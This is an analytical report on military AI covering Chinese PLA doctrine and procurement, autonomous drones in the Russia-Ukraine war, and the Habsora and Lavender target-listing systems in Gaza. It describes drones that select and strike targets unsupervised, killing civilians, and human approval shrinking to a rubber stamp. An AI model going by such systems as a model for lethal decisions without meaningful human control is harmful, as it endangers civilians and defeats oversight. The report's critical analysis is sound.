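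The PLA wants speed because it expects to win by paralysing its opponent. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a theory of "system destruction", in which the PLA would hit the sensors, communication networks and command systems that hold an opponent's forces together. AI would help to find the weak points. If a mobile radar stays in one place for half an hour, a force that needs forty minutes to find it, confirm it and assign a missile will strike after it has moved. Yuan (2026) notes that Chinese analysts also expect an advantage for whoever moves first, and a chance of "overtaking on a curve".

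In the summer of 2026, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Other scholars in the same issue proposed a more limited role, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop their plans, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. Both proposals would fit Xi's call in July for wider military use of AI and uncrewed systems.

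### Commanders without combat experience

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so hardly any serving officers have commanded troops in combat. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) also describes big data and predictive software as a substitute for modern combat experience.

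But software also needs data to learn from, and the Chinese specialists whose articles Bresnick studied complained that some military records exist only on paper, that the services struggle to share data, and that exercises lack the scale and intensity of battle. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* cites a prediction by the analyst Rob Pierce that fear of visible failure will lead officers to script exercises and exaggerate their readiness. If he is right, a model trained on the results would learn from staged battles in which the enemy always loses as planned.

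PLA writers acknowledge at least part of the difficulty. PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Its November article *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argues that AI lets commanders see more and calculate faster but does not remove uncertainty. According to the article, the uncertainty is now better hidden and present in every link of the chain of command.

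### Party control and distrust of initiative

The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party. Political commissars share command with regular officers at every level, from army headquarters to submarines on patrol (Military Times, *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*, 2025). This lets the Party monitor its officers, but the American research organisation RAND (2026) found that it also slows decisions.

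Suppose software finds an enemy ship in 20 seconds, and the captain, the commissar and a distant headquarters then take 15 minutes to agree on an attack. Software that works twice as fast saves 10 seconds. To save more, the PLA would have to drop one approval or turn it into a formality.

Many Western armies try to shorten such delays through mission command, in which a senior officer sets the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it. Chinese doctrine prescribes this too, but *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) finds that Xi's concentration of power and his insistence on Party discipline work against it. RAND thinks micromanagement may leave front-line units with autonomy in name only.

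Leaders might instead keep tight control and "skip echelon" more often, bypassing the chain of command to give orders directly to lower formations. NGAUS's *China's Military May Discard Its Rigid Command Structure* describes this option from the RAND study. Software that shows a headquarters in Beijing each battalion's location and fuel level would make skipping echelons easier. According to the same study, giving lower units more freedom without improving their discipline could make them more aggressive. That could lead to escalation even without automation.

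Xi's purges have worsened the shortage of experienced commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, according to War on the Rocks. That left the Central Military Commission, which normally has seven members, with only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

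Specialists disagree about how much this weakens the PLA. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues that the PLA remains focused on upholding Party rule rather than preparing for war, while Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, argues the opposite.

### Will China delegate less to machines, or more?

People draw opposite predictions from the Party's refusal to let officers act alone. Some think it may refuse to let machines act alone too, while others think it may prefer machines because it distrusts its officers.

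The best support for expecting less delegation comes from PLA Daily, the Chinese military's own newspaper. The War on the Rocks essay draws on more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. A keyword search found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. That was only slightly faster growth than in coverage of AI overall, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same years, and in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled. A firmer conclusion than growing caution is that the editors, who print nothing without institutional approval, kept the principle that human commanders make the final decision while their enthusiasm for AI increased.

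The principle concerns who formally decides, which leaves a lot of room for machine autonomy. PLA Daily also describes commanders delegating limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene, which amounts to a human on the loop. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* reports that two American officials told The New York Times China was experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own and developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. If they are right, the Party's concern for political control has not stopped the PLA from working on autonomous weapons.

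Those who expect more delegation can point to the decision aids that the PLA wants for its officers. The War on the Rocks essay goes further and attributes both the purges and the turn to AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. This is plausible, but Xi could distrust his officers without trusting software, and PLA researchers have many doubts about software. The decision aids also still advise an officer.

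Both predictions treat two kinds of delegation as one. An army can hand a lieutenant's decisions to a machine without giving up central control. A drone that attacks only what headquarters has programmed it to attack has no political loyalties, so the Party might well consider it more obedient than a lieutenant. That holds only while the drone behaves predictably and nobody hacks it. How much China delegates to machines may therefore depend more on how reliable they become than on its ideology. For now, the public evidence best fits an army that wants machine advice at many levels but reserves the formal decision for commanders.

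Formal approval could still be a weak check in such an army. An officer whose superiors doubt his judgment, and can see afterwards that he overruled the software, has a strong career reason to approve whatever it recommends, which would reinforce automation bias. Senior commanders might also reserve so many decisions for themselves that recommendations produced quickly would then wait for their approval. Bresnick warns in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from making good use of these systems. There are no public figures on how often Chinese officers accept, reject or delay acting on a machine's recommendation.

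### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Procurement records are more concrete than doctrine. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months after signing, which suggests the requests were for prototypes and experiments. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA asked for software to recognise ships, submarines, satellites and camouflaged soldiers, and to combine data from many kinds of sensor.

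Other requests went beyond sensing. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which would suit a central headquarters. Several were for tools to predict political tensions and social unrest from news, social media and business data.

Those forecasting tools could affect a crisis even if they don't control weapons. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways of signalling to China if Beijing relies on software to interpret events. For instance, Washington might pull back an aircraft carrier to show restraint, but a program trained on past campaigns might classify the move as preparation for an attack. If Chinese leaders then put their missile forces on alert, the result would be inadvertent escalation.

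The figure of 9,000 is based on CSET's definition of "AI-related", which includes virtual-reality equipment and data collection. CSET did not count requests by military task, so the number that concerned targeting is unknown. It found no requests for major weapons, but its sample excluded classified documents, and it largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later papers. The study therefore cannot show that China is buying few autonomous weapons. It also does not show which requests led to a working product. The original documents are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check CSET's reading of them.

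*Artificial Eyes*, a narrower study by the private intelligence company Recorded Future, examines generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. It draws on procurement records, patent applications, academic papers and contractors' statements, but its public summary doesn't say how many procurement records it used. The papers and patents it dates run from November 2023 to December 2024, and it follows the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models into early 2025. It concludes that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work. The evidence that the PLA uses a DeepSeek model for this work is a contractor's claim to have supplied one.

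PLA researchers were less confident than the sellers. In a June 2024 paper, a team that included Academy of Military Science staff described adapting an open model from Meta for intelligence analysis, but warned that current language models invented facts too often for direct use on open-source material. In February 2024, other academy researchers had written that the limits of such models could have catastrophic consequences inside command systems.

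Recorded Future says that a model trained to follow Communist Party ideology may produce less objective analysis. FPRI notes that subordinates already filter intelligence to suit the leadership, and a model trained on their reports would repeat that filtering faster.

### What the September 2025 parade proved

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed uncrewed land and sea vehicles and drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, a Taiwanese report, also lists "robot wolves", robot dogs fitted with weapons or reconnaissance equipment.

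A parade can show that a machine exists and that the leadership wants foreigners to see it, but not that the machine can pick out a target or cope with jamming, or that any unit has enough of them and knows how to use them. At an earlier display, the 2016 Zhuhai air show, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, but the destruction of a missile launcher appeared only in an animated film.

The parade still led the Pentagon to conclude that the United States was behind in uncrewed combat aircraft, according to three American officials, and officials pressed American companies to hurry. Anduril, a Californian defence company, began producing similar drones in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. China thus sped up the American programme without showing what its own aircraft could do in combat.

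Chieh Chung of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told UDN that the PLA's drones still carry out single missions for their own units and cannot yet fight as a swarm of any size. The American officials were describing systems in development, so the two accounts are compatible. However, officials who want larger budgets may exaggerate a rival's progress, and a Taiwanese analyst also has an interest in how capable the PLA appears.

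The PLA has also publicised a test of decision support. The National University of Defense Technology developed what reports call a digital chief of staff, which uses a language model to identify important information that commanders lack. Researchers compared it with five military experts, with an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated beach landing. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian summary of a South China Morning Post story, reports that the command team worked 43 per cent faster. Under jamming, the system recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In one episode, it flagged that information about the enemy's reserves was missing and recommended sending scouts, who could uncover an ambush.

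The comparison group of five people is very small, and neither figure measures whether the decisions were right. The researchers also reported that the system performs poorly with a new commander because it has no record of that person's past decisions. This is a problem for an army that keeps replacing its officers.

### Chinese scholars on losing control

In official Chinese thinking, a skilled government can steer a crisis and even benefit from it. PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could help achieve political aims. This approach depends on being able to stop escalating at a chosen point, and many Chinese specialists now doubt that this will be possible with AI.

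Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Almost all of those that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Operations may move too fast for leaders to intervene, particularly if they have let machines decide. Commanders may not understand why a system behaved as it did and may misjudge what will happen next. Some scholars feared that competing countries would field systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then cause accidental escalation by setting off a conflict. One group wrote of autonomous systems pushing the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

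Several of these writers worried particularly about nuclear war. They feared that unexplained behaviour by AI could make nuclear command systems less reliable, and that cyberattacks or autonomous weapons might threaten those systems. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies set out several ways AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

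Bresnick's longer CSET study gives a better idea of who holds such views. From 130 Chinese journal articles published between 2020 and 2022, he selected 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. They raised concerns about automation bias, attacks on friendly forces and civilian deaths, as well as escalation. They were writing in Chinese for other specialists, so they were probably not trying to reassure foreigners.

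The articles are weaker evidence of what the PLA will do. None is official guidance, censorship may have removed the bluntest criticism, and the sample ends before current models arrived. Most of the writers still wanted China to build these systems, because they considered them its best chance of winning a future war. Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would change its approach to crises. Beijing had cut military channels with Washington after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and did not answer the American defence secretary's calls during the 2023 balloon incident. Refusing contact becomes more dangerous if software also shortens the time in which a call could help.

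### How little is known about systems in service

NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot measure how far AI has entered China's current forces because they lack systematic and reliable information. It describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. The digital chief of staff is among the few systems that reports connect to actual units, but the reports disagree about its status. According to Digi24, the PLA is reportedly integrating it into battalion command. Chieh instead describes battalion-level trials of a tool of this kind in early 2026, and says it might serve front-line commanders once the technology matures.

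The PLA has not been at war, so outsiders have no wrecked drones to examine and no strike records to compare with its promises. It appears to have published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that would show who can approve an autonomous weapon or waive a test. Chinese specialists have told their colleagues that testing standards were too weak. The purges show that Xi punishes officers, but the PLA is not publicly known to have investigated anyone over a targeting error made by software. An American captain who meets a Chinese drone at sea has to guess whether a person must approve its attack.

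## Autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Unlike China, Russia and Ukraine have fought with drones for years, so outsiders can study the results. Both countries have apparently let drones choose their own targets, and people have apparently died as a result. In most attacks, though, a person still chooses the target.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary small attack drone steers it and receives its video by radio. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. Defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the pilot needs it most, and the drone crashes or misses. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming, counter-jamming and frequency switching in Ukraine.

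Engineers have found two ways around jamming. One is to connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable. The cable can't be jammed, but it can snag and it limits how far the drone can fly. The other is to have software on the drone do the pilot's work, so that the drone can finish the attack after it loses the link.

Ukrainian forces recovered a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane, that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna or video link, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. Without a radio link, there was nothing for Ukraine to jam, and most of its drone detectors could not give a warning because they work by picking up control signals. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, wrote that "a drone detector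 no longer saves you," as quoted in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

A drone without a radio link cannot have a human on the loop, because no one can call off its attack after launch. If a bus stops beside the target, no operator can see it or turn the drone away. Jamming protects the people near the jammer, but it has also given both armies a reason to build weapons that no one can supervise in flight.

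Defenders may now have to mislead a drone's camera instead of jamming its radio. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* discussed why jamming may be losing its effect and what dummy targets can achieve against AI guidance.

### Navigation, final guidance and target selection

Suppose a Ukrainian crew wants to destroy a truck ten kilometres behind Russian lines.

With automatic navigation, the drone finds its own way to the target area, for example by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. This replaces satellite positioning, which both sides jam. A person still has to pick the target or give the drone a fixed point to hit in advance.

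With final guidance, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on a screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

When a drone selects its own target, it searches the area and attacks an object that its software labels as a truck, for example. No person has chosen that object. Only target selection makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

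People often call all three functions "autonomous", which causes much of the confusion about this war. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, but the operator still selects the target and orders the strike. Each function requires a camera and a small computer, so investigators have to read the software to tell the functions apart.

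The best-known figures on drones' success rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage a target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army that used to need five to ten drones for one success would now need one or two. Bondar adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces may expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. That may be accurate enough for a fuel depot, but in a residential street the drone could hit the house next to its target.

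She also reports that software can now recognise targets in combat from an average of one kilometre away, up from 300 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers a kilometre in 36 seconds and 300 metres in 11. The longer range lets software take over before the drone gets near the jammer.

Breaking Defense reported these figures in March 2025, so they are old for a war in which both sides constantly change their equipment. They measure drones that navigate for themselves and don't show how often a drone that selects its own target selects the right one, which neither army publishes.

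Neither army publishes how many of its drones have each function. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both sides as adding limited AI features to new models. Final guidance has since become common. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that final guidance was the only large-scale use of machine vision until summer 2026.

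Machine target selection is much rarer but seems to be growing on the Russian side. In autumn 2026, Beskrestnov said Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. For comparison, a Pentagon official cited in NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* expected Ukraine alone to build six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month.

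### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svyryn, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that no person had made the final choice of target.

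Operators had apparently programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to look for an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank. The drone never got that far because, according to The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона*, it failed to fly round the building beside the station.

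A person decided to attack a petrol station in a city and sent an explosive drone, which flew into a wall and killed three people. The software does not seem to have mistaken them for a target, though its navigation error explains why they died where they did. A drone that navigated better might have hit the propane and killed more people. A pilot with a working video link might have seen people sheltering there and turned away, or might have attacked anyway.

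Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded, on evidence of varying strength, that the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could be following a programmed route.

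Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are powerful enough to recognise objects in video. Nvidia confirmed that a device photographed by the newspaper was one of its products, and said that it does not sell these computers in Russia but cannot trace every resale. The hardware shows what the drones could do, but not what software they were running.

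The software is the best evidence. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so their experts could see the stored pictures of terrain and read the code, which showed what kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that developers had trained the system in virtual reality to track particular objects.

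The case rests partly on the assumption that the drone that killed the three people was built like two others that failed to explode. New York Times reporters saw those two, which Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in their article. The assumption is reasonable for drones launched in the same campaign, but the Molniya that Mediafax described had a different computer board, a FlyCore FC-202, so Russia may be trying several versions. Ukrainians also did the technical analysis, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Bondar told The New York Times that, if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians.

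Almost certainly nobody was steering the drone when it hit the wall. Its software was probably meant to pick the final target. We may never know whether the software had picked one before the drone crashed.

### How Russia tested and spread the technology

Russia probably developed this capability on another drone, the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Russia flew it in groups of two to about six. Bondar writes in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and that they seemed to coordinate by recognising markings painted on each other. Most of this evidence also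 comes from Ukraine. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that other sources had not confirmed the Ukrainian classification of the V2U.

Shortly before the petrol station attack, Beskrestnov found the same arrangement of camera and computer on a Molniya and called it "a bad sign". He believed Russia had been using the V2U to train its software. Russia mass-produces the cheap Molniya, so software that works on one could soon be on thousands.

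According to Bondar, Russia tends to let civilian engineers experiment quickly and to expand a project only once it has worked in battle. This is an efficient way to develop weapons, but the people in the test area bear the risk. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Local services told The New York Times that the targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites.

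Russia has no publicly known rule requiring a person to approve each attack. The flights continued after the three deaths, and months later Beskrestnov counted dozens a day. Moscow may not regard the attack as an error if petrol stations were among its intended targets.

### Ukraine's "Terminator" test

Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones in about mid-2024. In an interview New Scientist published on 10 June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew to a set area, searched it with AI and attacked what they found, with no video and no way to recall them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews then flew ordinary drones over the area and, he said, found a couple of soldiers and one truck.

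The evidence for this is much thinner than for the Russian strike. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has released video or other direct proof of the attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyi also makes drones, so he has a commercial interest in reports that they work well.

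If his account is accurate, the Ukrainian drones had much broader instructions than the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. They were to attack everything in an area, while the Russian software apparently looked for certain objects at one address. A search afterwards can find bodies, but it cannot show whether one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender when the drone attacked, and the law of war protects soldiers in both situations.

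The heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross warned this year that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* said this had already happened, and one, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins, dated it to the Ukrainian test. The two organisations want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects an operator can't predict. A ban on targeting people would clearly cover drones that attack soldiers, but it might not cover a drone that searches for propane tanks, even though that is the one known to have killed civilians.

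### Ukraine's rule on human approval

24 Kanal reports that Kokhanovskyi's test remained a one-off because Ukrainian rules effectively forbid AI from making the final decision to strike. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, likewise says that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. But it also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. The ministry may apply the requirement when it approves individual systems, without ever having set out a general policy. If so, outsiders cannot tell who may grant an exception, though they can for the American directive.

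Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw the final guidance that Ukrainian units use routinely, so 24 Kanal's version is more believable. It also matches the account of Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, who said that his unit's drones lock on to targets, track them and fly the last metres by themselves, but that the unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

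Human approval of a shot can be very quick. In May 2026 soldiers of the 20th Unmanned Systems Brigade used an AI gun turret against Russian fibre-optic drones. Konyk (2026) reported in *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret meant to counter fibre-optic drones at front line* that the turret detects and tracks each drone and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the shot with a single button press. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His concern about automation bias is reasonable, though a careless press of this turret's button usually destroys only a drone.

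Statements by Ukraine's leaders are harder to reconcile with the rule. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced that a "mother drone" had carried out its first combat mission. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says*, the drone can release two smaller drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines, and these then find and hit targets such as aircraft by themselves. It is hard to see how a person could verify each target at that distance unless the crew had chosen it before launch.

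In July 2026, just after losing his post as defence minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Censor.NET's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно выбирают цель*. He said the system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and had killed no civilians, though nobody outside the programme can check the claim about civilians. If he is right, the ministry was conducting autonomous attacks while prohibiting them, and it must have treated tests as an exception.

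### Why each side accepts these errors

Ukraine's most pressing reason to automate its front line is a shortage of soldiers. 444's *A leváltott ukrán védelmi miniszter szerint Ukrajna lassan elveszíteni látszik az Oroszország* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters interview with Fedorov, describes thinly spread infantry positions held largely by unmotivated conscripts. Fedorov thought sensors, automated gun turrets and drones could replace most front-line infantry. In Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, he said that "robots and drones should fight wherever possible" because this would save soldiers' lives.

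Fedorov also told Reuters that Ukraine was slowly losing and had a few months to make the decisions that could turn the war around. A government that believes this will accept errors that would get a programme cancelled in peacetime. But Fedorov was campaigning to get his job back, and the president's office replied that he had spoken positively about the war until he lost that job.

Russia has not explained why it uses these drones, so its reasons have to be inferred. It faces the same jamming as Ukraine, and drones without pilots save trained people for either army. The two sides differ more clearly in the targets they have apparently set for their drones. Russia has given other governments assurances about reducing harm, but Ukrainian investigators say it trained drones to recognise civilian fuel installations and sent them into a city. Fedorov described Ukraine's targets in Crimea as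 military equipment and fuel stores. Ukraine has another reason to be careful there because it regards Crimea's residents as its own citizens, though fuel stores can also have civilian workers.

Ukraine also has more to lose abroad than Russia does. By early July it had signed six agreements to share or sell drone technology, and more than 20 other countries were working to join the scheme, according to NV. American forces were to receive Ukrainian drones for testing. A video of an autonomous Ukrainian drone killing a family could threaten those agreements, and with them weapons that Ukraine can't replace. At the United Nations, Ukraine has supported resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. Russia is already under sanctions and gets many of its components through intermediaries, so another scandal would do it little further harm. Ukrainian officials estimate that about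 60 per cent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons come through China, The Insider reports.

Foreign scrutiny may not be the main cause of Ukraine's restraint. Its commanders also have a practical reason to keep a person involved. Positions along the front line are scattered and often change hands, and a drone that attacks every soldier in an area will attack Ukrainian troops if it drifts across the line. Partners' opinions also did not prevent the tests in Crimea, though they may have influenced where Ukraine tested and how much it disclosed.

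### Has autonomy made the war more intense?

Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war when autonomous drones appeared, so autonomy could not have started it. Autonomy could still have increased the killing or spread it to new places.

Most of the change at the front came before machines chose targets. Fedorov said that drones now cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties there, and in most of those attacks a person picked the target. If final guidance and automatic navigation work even roughly as well as Bondar found, they must have added to the toll. For every 1,000 drones launched, raising the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent would increase the number of successful attacks from 150 to 750. Part of that gain, however, only restores effectiveness that drones had lost to jamming.

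The case that autonomy has widened the war is stronger behind the front. Ukraine's drone strikes on Crimea became more frequent in 2026, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffering 'one crisis after another' as Ukraine's drones hammer Crimea* (2026) quotes Fedorov attributing this to a "new technological stage of the war". Ukraine has also damaged refineries deep inside Russia, causing fuel shortages across the country. Some of its long-range drones reportedly navigate by matching the terrain below them, so they can reach places where satellite signals fail. But Ukraine also built more drones and extended their range over the same period, and Fedorov did not say how much each change contributed.

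Fedorov rejected the idea that the Crimea strikes were escalation. Interfax-Ukraine's *Федоров: Працюємо над збільшенням технологічної можливості* quotes him as saying that Vladimir Putin had already escalated as far as he could, by firing ballistic missiles at central Kyiv and sending 600 to 800 drones at a time against the city. That is an exaggeration from a minister defending his own campaign, since Russia has not used nuclear weapons. Still, a government whose capital is under attack on that scale has little reason to treat one more drone as a new kind of provocation just because software chose its target.

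Automatic navigation, the least controversial of the three functions, has therefore probably done the most to intensify this war, by helping more drones reach their targets and making it possible to strike targets far from the front. Drones that select their own targets are still a small part of the fighting. So far they have mainly changed how some attacks happen and made it harder to find out who chose the target.

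## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

The best-known military software in the wars in Gaza and Iran helped produce lists of people and places to attack. It did not fire weapons, and officers approved the strikes. Israel and the United States both describe this as human control, which is formally correct. But a staff that suddenly receives hundreds of targets must either check each one less carefully or leave most of them waiting.

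### From raw data to an approved strike

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how such a process might run with current AI. The software takes in intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles, and posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military traffic. It combines them into a ranked list of targets. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians.

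An analyst picks a target, and the software suggests ways to strike it by matching aircraft with bombs. If the target prepares to move, the analyst can ask for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software may then suggest a bomb with a larger blast and raise its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that extra harm against the chance that the target escapes.

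The commander makes a real decision, but the software has already narrowed the options. The commander sees the target at the top of the list and probably not the 400th. Checking an entry properly means going back to the intercepts and pictures, which takes up the time the software was supposed to save.

The number of mistakes that get through depends heavily on choices people make beforehand. They decide what confidence score a name or building needs before the software adds it to the list, how much of the evidence an officer must examine, and how many civilian deaths a commander may accept.

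### What Habsora and Lavender reportedly did

Most of what is publicly known about Israel's systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an online outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Both investigations relied on anonymous intelligence sources.

+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, from late 2023, described Habsora ("the Gospel" in Hebrew). The article linked the destruction in the first weeks of the war to a combination of the army's wider permission to bomb non-military targets, its looser limits on expected civilian deaths, and its use of AI to generate more potential targets than ever before. Habsora could produce targets almost automatically, according to the extract in Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023). One source said the army knew the harm from each strike in advance: "We know exactly how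 much collateral damage there is in every home." If so, officers went ahead with strikes knowing how many civilians were likely to die, rather than being misled by the software.

Lavender, the subject of the second investigation, in April 2024, marked people rather than buildings. According to Fortune (2024), it reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many of a militant's supposed characteristics they matched. Its dataset also included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

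The intelligence officers told +972 that the army knew Lavender was right only about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Yet the officers said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake, such as a rescue worker. One officer put the time at about 20 seconds and called the human role a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone, or to look at the raw intelligence.

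The army also reportedly raised the number of bystanders it was willing to kill. A copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database cites two sources who said that, in the first weeks of the war, officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative marked by Lavender. The army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. It several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians in an attack on a battalion or brigade commander. One officer reported personally approving the bombing of "hundreds" of homes of alleged junior operatives. Another said the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people.

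### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. It also said commanders assess the expected military gain and civilian harm case by case, and do not strike if the harm would be excessive. The IDF "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

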